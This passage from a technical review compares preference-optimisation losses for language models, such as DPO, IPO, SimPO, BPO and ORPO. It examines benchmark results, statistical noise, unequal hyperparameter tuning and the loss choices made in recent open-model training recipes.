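| λ | Win rate against preferred answers (%) |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 48.0 |
| 0 | 53.5 |
| 0.5 | 52.5 |
| 1 | 56.5 |
| 1.2 | 57.0 |
| 1.5 | 53.5 |
| 2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 46.0 |

The eight settings average 51.8%, and the best scores 57.0%, which is 5.2 points higher. Noise alone could produce this gap, because if the settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best would still beat the average by about 5 to 7 points. But the scores rise and fall fairly smoothly with λ, which would be unusual for pure noise.

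A comparison within the BPO family also gives a sense of the noise. SBA at λ = 0 is the KLIEP loss divided by 4, and SBA at λ = 1 is the LSIF loss divided by 8. Dividing a loss by a constant changes neither its optimum nor how much one pair counts relative to another. Yet SBA scored 5 points higher than KLIEP and 6 points higher than LSIF. Kim and colleagues attribute such gains to a more suitable gradient size, but their optimiser, RMSprop, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, which should cancel most of a constant factor. Whether the cause is gradient size or chance, the weighting of pairs does not explain these differences.

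The result for summarisation is stronger. On Reddit posts, a GPT-J model trained with SBA won 61.0% of comparisons with the preferred summaries, against 47.0% for DPO and 52.5% for f-PO. SBA's lead over DPO is two to three standard errors. The SBA model used λ = −0.5, which did no better than DPO in dialogue, so the best weighting seems to depend on the task.

BPO did less well in another team's tests. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied ratio matching to individual tokens and used SBA as a baseline. On six tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, SBA averaged 58.3% with Mistral 7B and 65.7% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 59.3% and 66.2% for DPO. These tests don't measure how much people like the answers, and the team may have spent less effort tuning a competing method. But *TokenRatio* also measured diversity on 100 prompts, and groups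 BPO with DPO among the methods whose answers became more alike.

### The Llama 3 score

BPO's best-known result is a 55.9% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which Kim and colleagues describe as the highest for a model based on Llama 3 8B.

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 |
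| IPO | 46.8 | 42.4 | 36.6 |
| DPO | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 |
| SimPO | 53.7 | 47.5 | 36.5 |
| BPO on SimPO's ratio | 55.9 | 51.5 | 38.0 |

The BPO model in the table uses SimPO's per-token ratio in place of DPO's. SimPO alone accounts for 5.5 points of BPO's 7.7-point lead over DPO, and changing the loss adds the other 2.2. BPO's 95% confidence interval on Arena-Hard, 35.5% to 39.7%, includes the scores of SimPO and IPO. Kim and colleagues took the baseline scores from earlier publications instead of retraining those models.

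SimPO's ratio also violates an assumption in BPO's derivation, that R becomes 1/R when the two answers trade places. SimPO subtracts γ whichever answer wins, so swapping the answers doesn't invert R. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one answer and γ = 1. The optimal difference in average log-probability, multiplied by β, is then 0.73 under SimPO's logistic loss and 0.41 under SBA with λ = −0.5, the setting used for Llama. Because these optima differ, comparing the two losses doesn't test the effect of changing the loss while keeping the target the same.

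The Mistral 7B experiment is a closer test, because Kim and colleagues also applied SBA to DPO's own ratio there. The length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% with DPO to 19.1% with SBA. The gain looks too large to be noise, since the reported standard deviations are about 1 point, but the DPO score again came from another team's training run.

### Capacity, optimisation or single labels?

Kim and colleagues motivate BPO with limited capacity and imperfect optimisation, but their experiments can't show which of the two matters because they vary the loss, λ and the sampling temperature, not the number of trainable parameters or the length of training. Nobody knows the true preference shares in their datasets, so the experiments also can't measure how close any model came to the shared optimum.

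Kim and colleagues find that a larger λ spreads the margins more widely, and suggest that this may explain the better results. But all three gaps could produce this spread. In a limited model, a larger λ shifts the compromise towards pairs with large margins. With early stopping, it brings strong preferences closer to their optimum. With single labels, it makes margins grow faster when the loss has no finite optimum for them. The clipping is a fourth possible explanation, since the paper describes it only for BPO.

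Training on artificial preferences could separate these causes, if the true share preferring each response is known and each pair has many labels. If early stopping is responsible, the differences between the trained models should shrink as training continues. If capacity is responsible, the differences should persist however long the models train, but shrink as more parameters become trainable. If the differences appear only with one label per pair, the cause is the data.

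### Curvature

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse the choice of loss without deriving it from the RLHF objective. They describe a method by its loss, the base policy it measures the margin against, and any restriction on the policy class. In these terms, DPO and IPO differ only in the loss. Their benchmark is the policy that minimises the expected loss on every pair at once, and they bound the KL divergence from it to the trained policy. The bound depends on how well the data cover the benchmark policy's answers and on the curvature of the loss.

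Curvature matters because a flat loss can be nearly minimal while the margin is still far off. The curvature of DPO's expected loss at the optimum is proportional to p(1−p), which is 0.25 when raters split evenly and 0.0099 when 99% of them agree. For the same small excess loss, the error in the margin can be five times as large on the pair with 99% agreement. A squared loss like IPO's has the same curvature everywhere. In a summarisation experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that IPO's loss did better than DPO's, and that removing the reference policy made results slightly but consistently worse. The Llama 3 scores are less clear on both points. IPO scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but above it on Arena-Hard, and SimPO did well without a reference policy, though it makes other changes too.

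Losses other than squared loss can also have even curvature. KLIEP, scaled as in SBA, has the same optimum as DPO, and its curvature there is 0.25 for every value of p. Even curvature helps the optimiser but adds no information about the raters. If 97 of 100 raters choose one answer in an isolated pair, every BPO loss fits a share of 97% to that answer once training has converged.

Agarwal and colleagues treat early stopping as a restriction on the policy class, but they assume that the restricted class still contains the benchmark policy. This assumption rules out the kind of misfit in the two-pair example, so their analysis doesn't address it.

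Whether one policy can be optimal on every pair also depends on the loss. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. Under Bradley–Terry, 94% then prefer A to C, and one policy can give DPO's optimal margin for all three pairs. IPO's optimal margins are proportional to 2p − 1, so the A–B and B–C margins would add up to the A–C margin only if 110% of raters preferred A to C, which is impossible. IPO has better curvature, but a policy that is optimal on every pair may not exist to serve as its benchmark.

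### Improving weak prompts without changing strong ones

A further limit applies even when the true preference shares are known, the model has unlimited capacity and optimisation is perfect. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) consider a reference policy that is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. They call a policy ideal if it reproduces the raters' preferences, so that an answer preferred by 75% of raters is three times as likely as its alternative. Ideally, training would improve the policy on the poor prompts without changing it on the good ones.

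They prove that no loss in a broad family can do this. The family contains every loss that compares an increasing function of each answer's trained-to-reference ratio and has at most one valley. This includes DPO, IPO and f-DPO. It also includes the BPO losses on DPO's ratio, because those losses always fall as the margin grows.

The formal proof covers the case where each prompt has one pair of answers and at least one good prompt has the same preference share as a bad prompt. The expected loss on a pair depends only on this share and on how far the policy has moved from the reference, so two pairs with the same share have the same optimal movement. If the policy has to move on the bad prompt, it also has to move on the good one, where any movement takes it away from the ideal.

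Suppose 75% of raters prefer the first answer on both prompts. The reference policy gives that answer 75% on the good prompt and 25% on the bad one. DPO's optimum multiplies both odds by 3^(1/β):

| | Good prompt | Bad prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 75% | 25% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 90% | 50% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 96% | 75% |

At β = 0.5, DPO corrects the policy exactly on the bad prompt but raises the good prompt's 75% to 96%. A separate β for each prompt would avoid the problem, but choosing the values would require knowing on which prompts the reference policy is already good.

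RLHF has the same limit because, with the true Bradley–Terry reward and the same β, its optimal policy is the target policy from the DPO theorem and produces exactly the percentages in the table. The preservation theorem is therefore not a reason to choose RLHF over DPO.

It also depends on what counts as harm. Moving from 75% to 96% raises the expected reward on the good prompt, since most raters prefer that answer. This shift is harmful only if the policy should reflect the raters' disagreement, for instance to keep its answers varied. RLHF and DPO optimize for a different goal, and the theorem describes a consequence of reaching it.

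Hu and colleagues propose explicit preference optimization (EXPO), which changes the goal of training. One version trains the policy's preference share, computed without the reference policy, towards a weighted average of the raters' share and the reference policy's share. If the reference policy has a weight of 0.2, the share for the good prompt stays at 75% and the share for the bad prompt rises to 65%. In a simulation with two prompts and three answers each, EXPO preserved performance on the good prompt while improving it on the bad one, but DPO, IPO and f-DPO did not.

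On a Llama 3 8B base model, this version of EXPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 20.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO. EXPO and DPO had the same raw win rate of 14.6%, so EXPO's advantage over DPO appears only after correcting for answer length.

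## Comparing losses with data, tuning and model size held equal

Researchers who propose a new loss usually run the comparison in which it wins, and some take DPO's scores from other teams' papers. A fairer test trains every loss with the same code, data and models. Two studies from 2026 attempt this, and both find that most changes to DPO's loss make little difference, although neither equalises the tuning completely.

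### Twenty versions of DPO on one task

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight training algorithms on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It also compared 20 versions of DPO on the 1.5B model, for a total of about 240 training runs. The methods that learn from fixed data differed only in their loss.

The main task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to the 7,473 training problems. Each trained model then answered 1,319 new problems with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. An answer counted only if the number was right and in the expected format.

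Li ran each of the 20 versions with five random seeds and compared it with DPO using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts. Nineteen comparisons would produce some false positives at the usual threshold of 0.05, so Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by 19 to give 0.0026. A selection of the results:

| Loss | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
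|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| EXO | 47.5 | 2.9 | −2.2 | 0.21 |
| FocalPO | 47.0 | 3.3 | −2.7 | 0.17 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

No version beat DPO by a significant amount, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

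But a test this strict misses fairly large differences. If two losses both vary between seeds as much as DPO does, their averages must differ by about 6 points to pass. Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, which can't be right, since ORPO's 4.1-point lead did not pass. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. ORPO may well be better than DPO on this task, but the study is too small to settle it.

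Li also discovered that a bug had kept the training data in the same order for every seed. Twelve of the 20 versions finished with identical training losses in all five runs, yet every version's accuracy varied between runs. Identical models should give identical answers under greedy decoding, so it isn't clear what this variation measures. For the main comparison, Li fixed the bug and retrained the 1.5B models with three seeds. DPO's accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%, but the methods ranked the same.

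### One point for the loss, fifty for model size

Li's summary of the study ranks design decisions by their effect. Model size accounts for about 50 percentage points, the training paradigm (supervised, preference-based or reinforcement learning) for about 10, training online instead of offline for about 9, and the loss for about 1.

The last figure seems too low. It matches the spread between DPO, IPO and KTO (a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad) before the bug fix, when all three scored between 51.2% and 52.4%. After the fix, the spread was 3.2 points. Among the 19 alternatives to DPO, the median absolute difference from DPO was 2.4 points, though noise accounts for part of that.

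The figure for model size is hard to compare with the others, because most of the gap between the models existed before any preference training, when the 0.5B model scored 19.6% and the 7B model scored 75.8%. The test also differed by size, with eight worked examples before each problem for the 7B model and none for the 0.5B model.

On other tasks, the methods scored almost the same. Five of the 1.5B models scored between 26.5% and 27.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. On three tests of science and common-sense reasoning, the trained models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%, compared with 59.3% for the untrained model. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. The general tests only partly support this conclusion. Maths training barely changed those scores, so we can't tell from them which loss would be better for training on general tasks.

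### Rankings that reverse with size

The same loss can be the worst choice for a small model and the best for a larger one.

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised training | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
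| SGRPO (reinforcement learning) | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO ranks last among the offline methods at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B. Supervised training scores 5 points above DPO at 1.5B but 7 points below it at 7B.

Li trained the 7B model with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices instead of all the weights, and this could have caused the reversal. To check, Li also trained the 3B model with LoRA and got nearly the same scores as with full training. Two of the three LoRA scores, 18.04% for supervised training and 6.90% for SimPO, are identical to those from full training, which is surprising for separate runs. Li did not run full training on the 7B model, so the effect of LoRA at that size remains unknown.

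SimPO's first place also depends on the scoring rule. Under a looser rule that doesn't require the expected format, its 7B score drops to 81.0%, behind DPO at 85.0%, IPO at 83.1% and KTO at 82.5%. Li attributes part of the reversal to SimPO's neat formatting. Format matters even more at 3B, where the untrained model gets 62.9% under the looser rule and only 10.7% under the strict one. Supervised training, DPO and SimPO all lower the 3B model's score under the looser rule, to between 41% and 44%.

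The study covers one model family, up to 7B parameters, with preferences that the models generated themselves. It includes no open-ended tasks, and greedy decoding hides any effect on the variety of answers. Maths problems have correct answers, so the data contain little of the disagreement that gives IPO and DPO different optima. Li acknowledges most of these limits.

### A common footing for eight losses

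Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, used open-ended tasks and tuned every loss. They first had to make the methods comparable, because DPO and most of its relatives start from a model that has been through supervised training and use β to scale the scores they compare. ORPO and a similar method, ASFT, have no β and train the base model in a single stage, with a supervised term added to the preference loss. Both methods also score an answer by its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is its average probability per token, instead of comparing it with a reference policy.

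Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the supervised term into a separate first stage and multiplied the odds score by β. The first of these changes had a large effect on Llama 3.1 8B, measured by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training procedure | ORPO (%) | ASFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, supervised term included | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Supervised first stage, then the same combined loss | 13.4 | 11.4 |
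| Supervised first stage, then the preference term alone | 24.1 | 16.4 |

DPO scored 23.4% in the same setup. Comparing the original one-stage ORPO with DPO would therefore have shown a gap of almost 9 points unrelated to how the two losses treat preferences. The first stage needs little data, since 5–10% of a dataset of 208,000 conversations was enough to reach at least 95% of the final score.

The original ORPO and ASFT in effect fix β at 1. Tuning it added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On a summarisation task with a 3B model, tuning it added 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT.

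They then trained models with each loss, using at least six values of β and usually three or four learning rates, and reported the best run.

| Loss | Type | Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard (%) | Best β for 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 0.003 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 0.001 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
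| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 0.5 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 0.003 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 0.0003 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 0.0003 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 0.1 |

Models trained with the four pairwise losses score within 1.5 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2, where each score has a standard error of about 0.8. Yet the losses have quite different optima. IPO's optimum has a finite margin even when all labels agree, and the optima of SimPO and ORPO don't depend on a reference policy. The similar scores suggest that the exact minimum of the loss matters less than how far training moves the policy, which β and the learning rate both affect.

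DPO's best β, 0.003, supports the same conclusion. At that value, the target policy for a pair with a 60/40 preference split shifts the odds by a factor of about 10^58. A penalty this weak hardly restrains the optimum, so it must be mostly the learning rate and the single epoch of training that limit how far the policy moves.

### Pairwise against pointwise losses

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss pushes the preferred answer's score up and the dispreferred answer's score down separately, regardless of the difference between them. Suppose β = 1 and the scores are 3 and 1, so the ranking is already right. DPO pushes the two scores apart with a gradient of magnitude 0.12 on each. ASFT pushes the preferred score up with a gradient of magnitude 0.05 and the dispreferred score down with one of 0.73, mainly because its loss keeps falling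 as the dispreferred score drops below zero.

On the 8B model, pairwise losses beat pointwise ones by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, the pairwise–pointwise split gives the largest difference. The gap was only 0.5 points on the 3B model. On the summarisation task, every loss except ASFT won more than 90% of comparisons, which leaves little room for a difference. Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 models on maths, where pairwise losses led by about 0.8 points at 7B and 1.5 points at 14B, averaged over six benchmarks.

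They attribute this pattern to model capacity. A pointwise loss makes the model adjust the average score of the answers to each prompt, which has no effect on their ranking. A model with little capacity does badly with either type of loss, and one with ample capacity can make this adjustment and still rank the answers well, so the gap should be widest at intermediate capacity.

To test this, they trained tiny networks with one to eight hidden units on 2,000 artificial pairs. For half of the prompts, they added 0.9 to the scores of both answers, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the two types of loss did about equally well with one hidden unit. Pairwise losses did better with three, and with more than four, all the losses performed about the same. Without the added 0.9, every loss ranked the pairs equally well at every network size.

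This is one of the few experiments that vary only capacity, but its scope is narrow. In such a simple network, DPO, SimPO and ORPO become the same loss, so the experiment can't show whether limited capacity affects them differently. The researchers also matched network sizes to language models only after seeing the results.

Preventing likelihood displacement evidently doesn't guarantee better answers. Cal-DPO, a pointwise loss, kept preferred answers from losing probability in Mouiche and Bahi's tests, but it scored 3.6 points below DPO on the 8B model.

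### How unequal tuning creates a winner

SimPO's settings in Li's study show what can go wrong. Li says that each of the 20 versions used its published defaults, and lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, so the score gap between two answers is much smaller than in DPO. With these settings, the loss reaches its target only when the preferred answer's tokens are on average e^5, or 148, times as likely as the other answer's. If they become 2.7 times as likely, the weight on the pair falls only from 0.62 to 0.60, so training keeps widening the gap on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

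*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) roughly follows the ranges in SimPO's original paper, using β from 2 to 10 and a target ratio of 1.3 to 1.6 per token. On Qwen 2.5 7B, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best β was 20 for SimPO and 0.1 for DPO. Giving both losses a β of 0.1 favors DPO, because that is 200 times smaller than SimPO's best value.

After tuning, SimPO scored 78.9% on GSM8K with Qwen 2.5 7B, and DPO scored 83.0%. In Li's study, SimPO was 10 points behind DPO at 1.5B and 2 points ahead at 7B. The training data and starting models differed, so the first result doesn't refute the reversal Li found, but it is a reason to doubt that SimPO is generally better at 7B.

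AlphaPO, which is SimPO with an added parameter that changes the shape of the reward, has a similar history. It was 8 points behind DPO in Li's study, but when Gorbatovski and colleagues searched more than 70 combinations of its settings on Qwen 2.5 7B, it averaged 29.5% on the maths benchmarks, within the 28.9% to 30.2% range of the other pairwise losses. *AlphaPO* (2025) attributes SimPO's strong results partly to careful tuning of β and γ.

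In papers that introduce a loss, the imbalance is more likely to favour the new method, because its inventors have much more reason to tune it than to tune DPO. This can create a lead in two ways. First, better settings may produce a better model. Tuning β alone raised ASFT's score by 8.3 points, while the best and worst pairwise losses on the same test were only 1.4 points apart. Second, the best of many runs may score highest partly by luck. If all settings were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 0.8 points, the best of 24 settings would beat a single DPO run by about 1.6 points on average.

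To reduce the effect of luck, Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged each loss's three best runs on the 8B model. Pairwise losses averaged between 25.7% and 27.1%, and pointwise losses between 20.3% and 22.8%, so the gap between the two types remained. Their searches weren't equal either. On the Qwen models, SimPO had up to 264 combinations of settings, while DPO had 24 at 7B. SimPO still came last of the four main pairwise losses there, so the larger search can't explain the ranking.

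### Why papers on single methods report larger gains

The size of a gain often depends on how weak the baseline is. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026), Mistral 7B Instruct scored 33.7% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with a new loss called RMiPO, about 13 points above its 20.3% with DPO. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 44.4% with RMiPO, only about 4 points above its 40.2% with DPO. SimPO reached 30.5% on Mistral, so most of the larger gain comes from DPO doing badly there.

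DPO's own score varies even more between papers. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, Yang and colleagues reported a DPO score 23 points lower than Liu and colleagues did. That difference is larger than almost any gain reported for a new loss.

Gains tend to be smaller when the baseline's hyperparameters are tuned as well as the new loss's. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a regularisation term to a length-normalised version of DPO and, for each strength of the term, picks the best run from a sweep over β, γ and the learning rate. The term raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points on three models, compared with a strength of zero.

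Gains from better data can also be mistaken for gains from a better loss. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) kept DPO's loss fixed and varied the answers in the training data. Improving the preferred answers while keeping the quality gap within each pair similar raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the preferred answers the same added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. A team that introduces a new loss together with a better dataset could easily credit the loss with several points that came from the data.

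The choice of benchmark also affects the comparison. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* compares DPO with a tuned SimPO on the same preference data and 8B starting model. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, DPO scored 63.4% and SimPO 62.4%. On AlpacaEval 2, the only open-ended chat test among them, DPO scored 36.1% and SimPO 28.4%. The small differences in maths in Li's study are therefore compatible with larger differences in conversation, such as BPO's lead in dialogue. However, picking the best of several settings probably inflated that lead.

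The evidence suggests that switching from one well-tuned pairwise loss to another usually changes chat benchmark scores by a point or two. SimPO's 7.7-point deficit is an exception, and it shows that losses can still score differently after a search over settings.

### What developers of open models chose

Accounts of recent open models describe more work on preference data than on losses. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, a talk about the late-2025 open model Olmo 3, date the "algorithm zoo" of DPO variants to 2023 and 2024. They fixed a disappointing DPO stage for Olmo 3 by changing the data. They included answers from weak models, used the worst answer to each prompt as the dispreferred one, and added pairs in which a small model's answer is preferred to an even smaller model's. Hugging Face ended up with similar data for its 3B model, SmolLM3.

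The pairs from small models come from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which compared DPO with SimPO on the kind of data that Olmo 3 later used. SimPO gained slightly less than DPO, as the developers of Tülu 3, another open model, had found earlier. The premise of training on such pairs is that the gap between two answers matters more than the quality of the better one, which is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' results. In Geng and Lambert's example, DPO on answers from weak models raised an 8B model's GSM8K score from 76.0% to 81.5%, while supervised training on such answers lowered it to 70.3%.

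The stages of training also interact. Geng and Lambert found that the worse of two supervised models became much better than the other after DPO. A team that picks the best supervised model first and then compares losses on it could miss the best combination of model and loss.

Models trained with DPO don't necessarily share the same loss. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applies DPO to six open models, including versions of OLMo 2 and SmolLM, on the recommendation of Tülu 3's developers. Its version of DPO divides the log-ratios by answer length and mostly uses β = 5, fifty times the original default. Dividing by length makes the log-ratios much smaller, so the larger β doesn't keep the policy fifty times as close to the reference model.

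*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open recipe that uses reinforcement learning instead of a direct preference loss. It trains the policy with an existing reward model and a penalty for long answers, using the prompts from Anthropic's dialogue dataset but not the human labels. The developers also tried a more diverse set of prompts, but the answers were hard for the reward model to score, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

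Li's reversals suggest testing a loss on the model that will be trained with it. Hugging Face already does this, and its guide *The Smol Training Playbook* advises against running such tests on a different base model because behaviour depends too much on the model. Preference training is short enough to repeat on the target model, so the team saves computing time by using smaller datasets.
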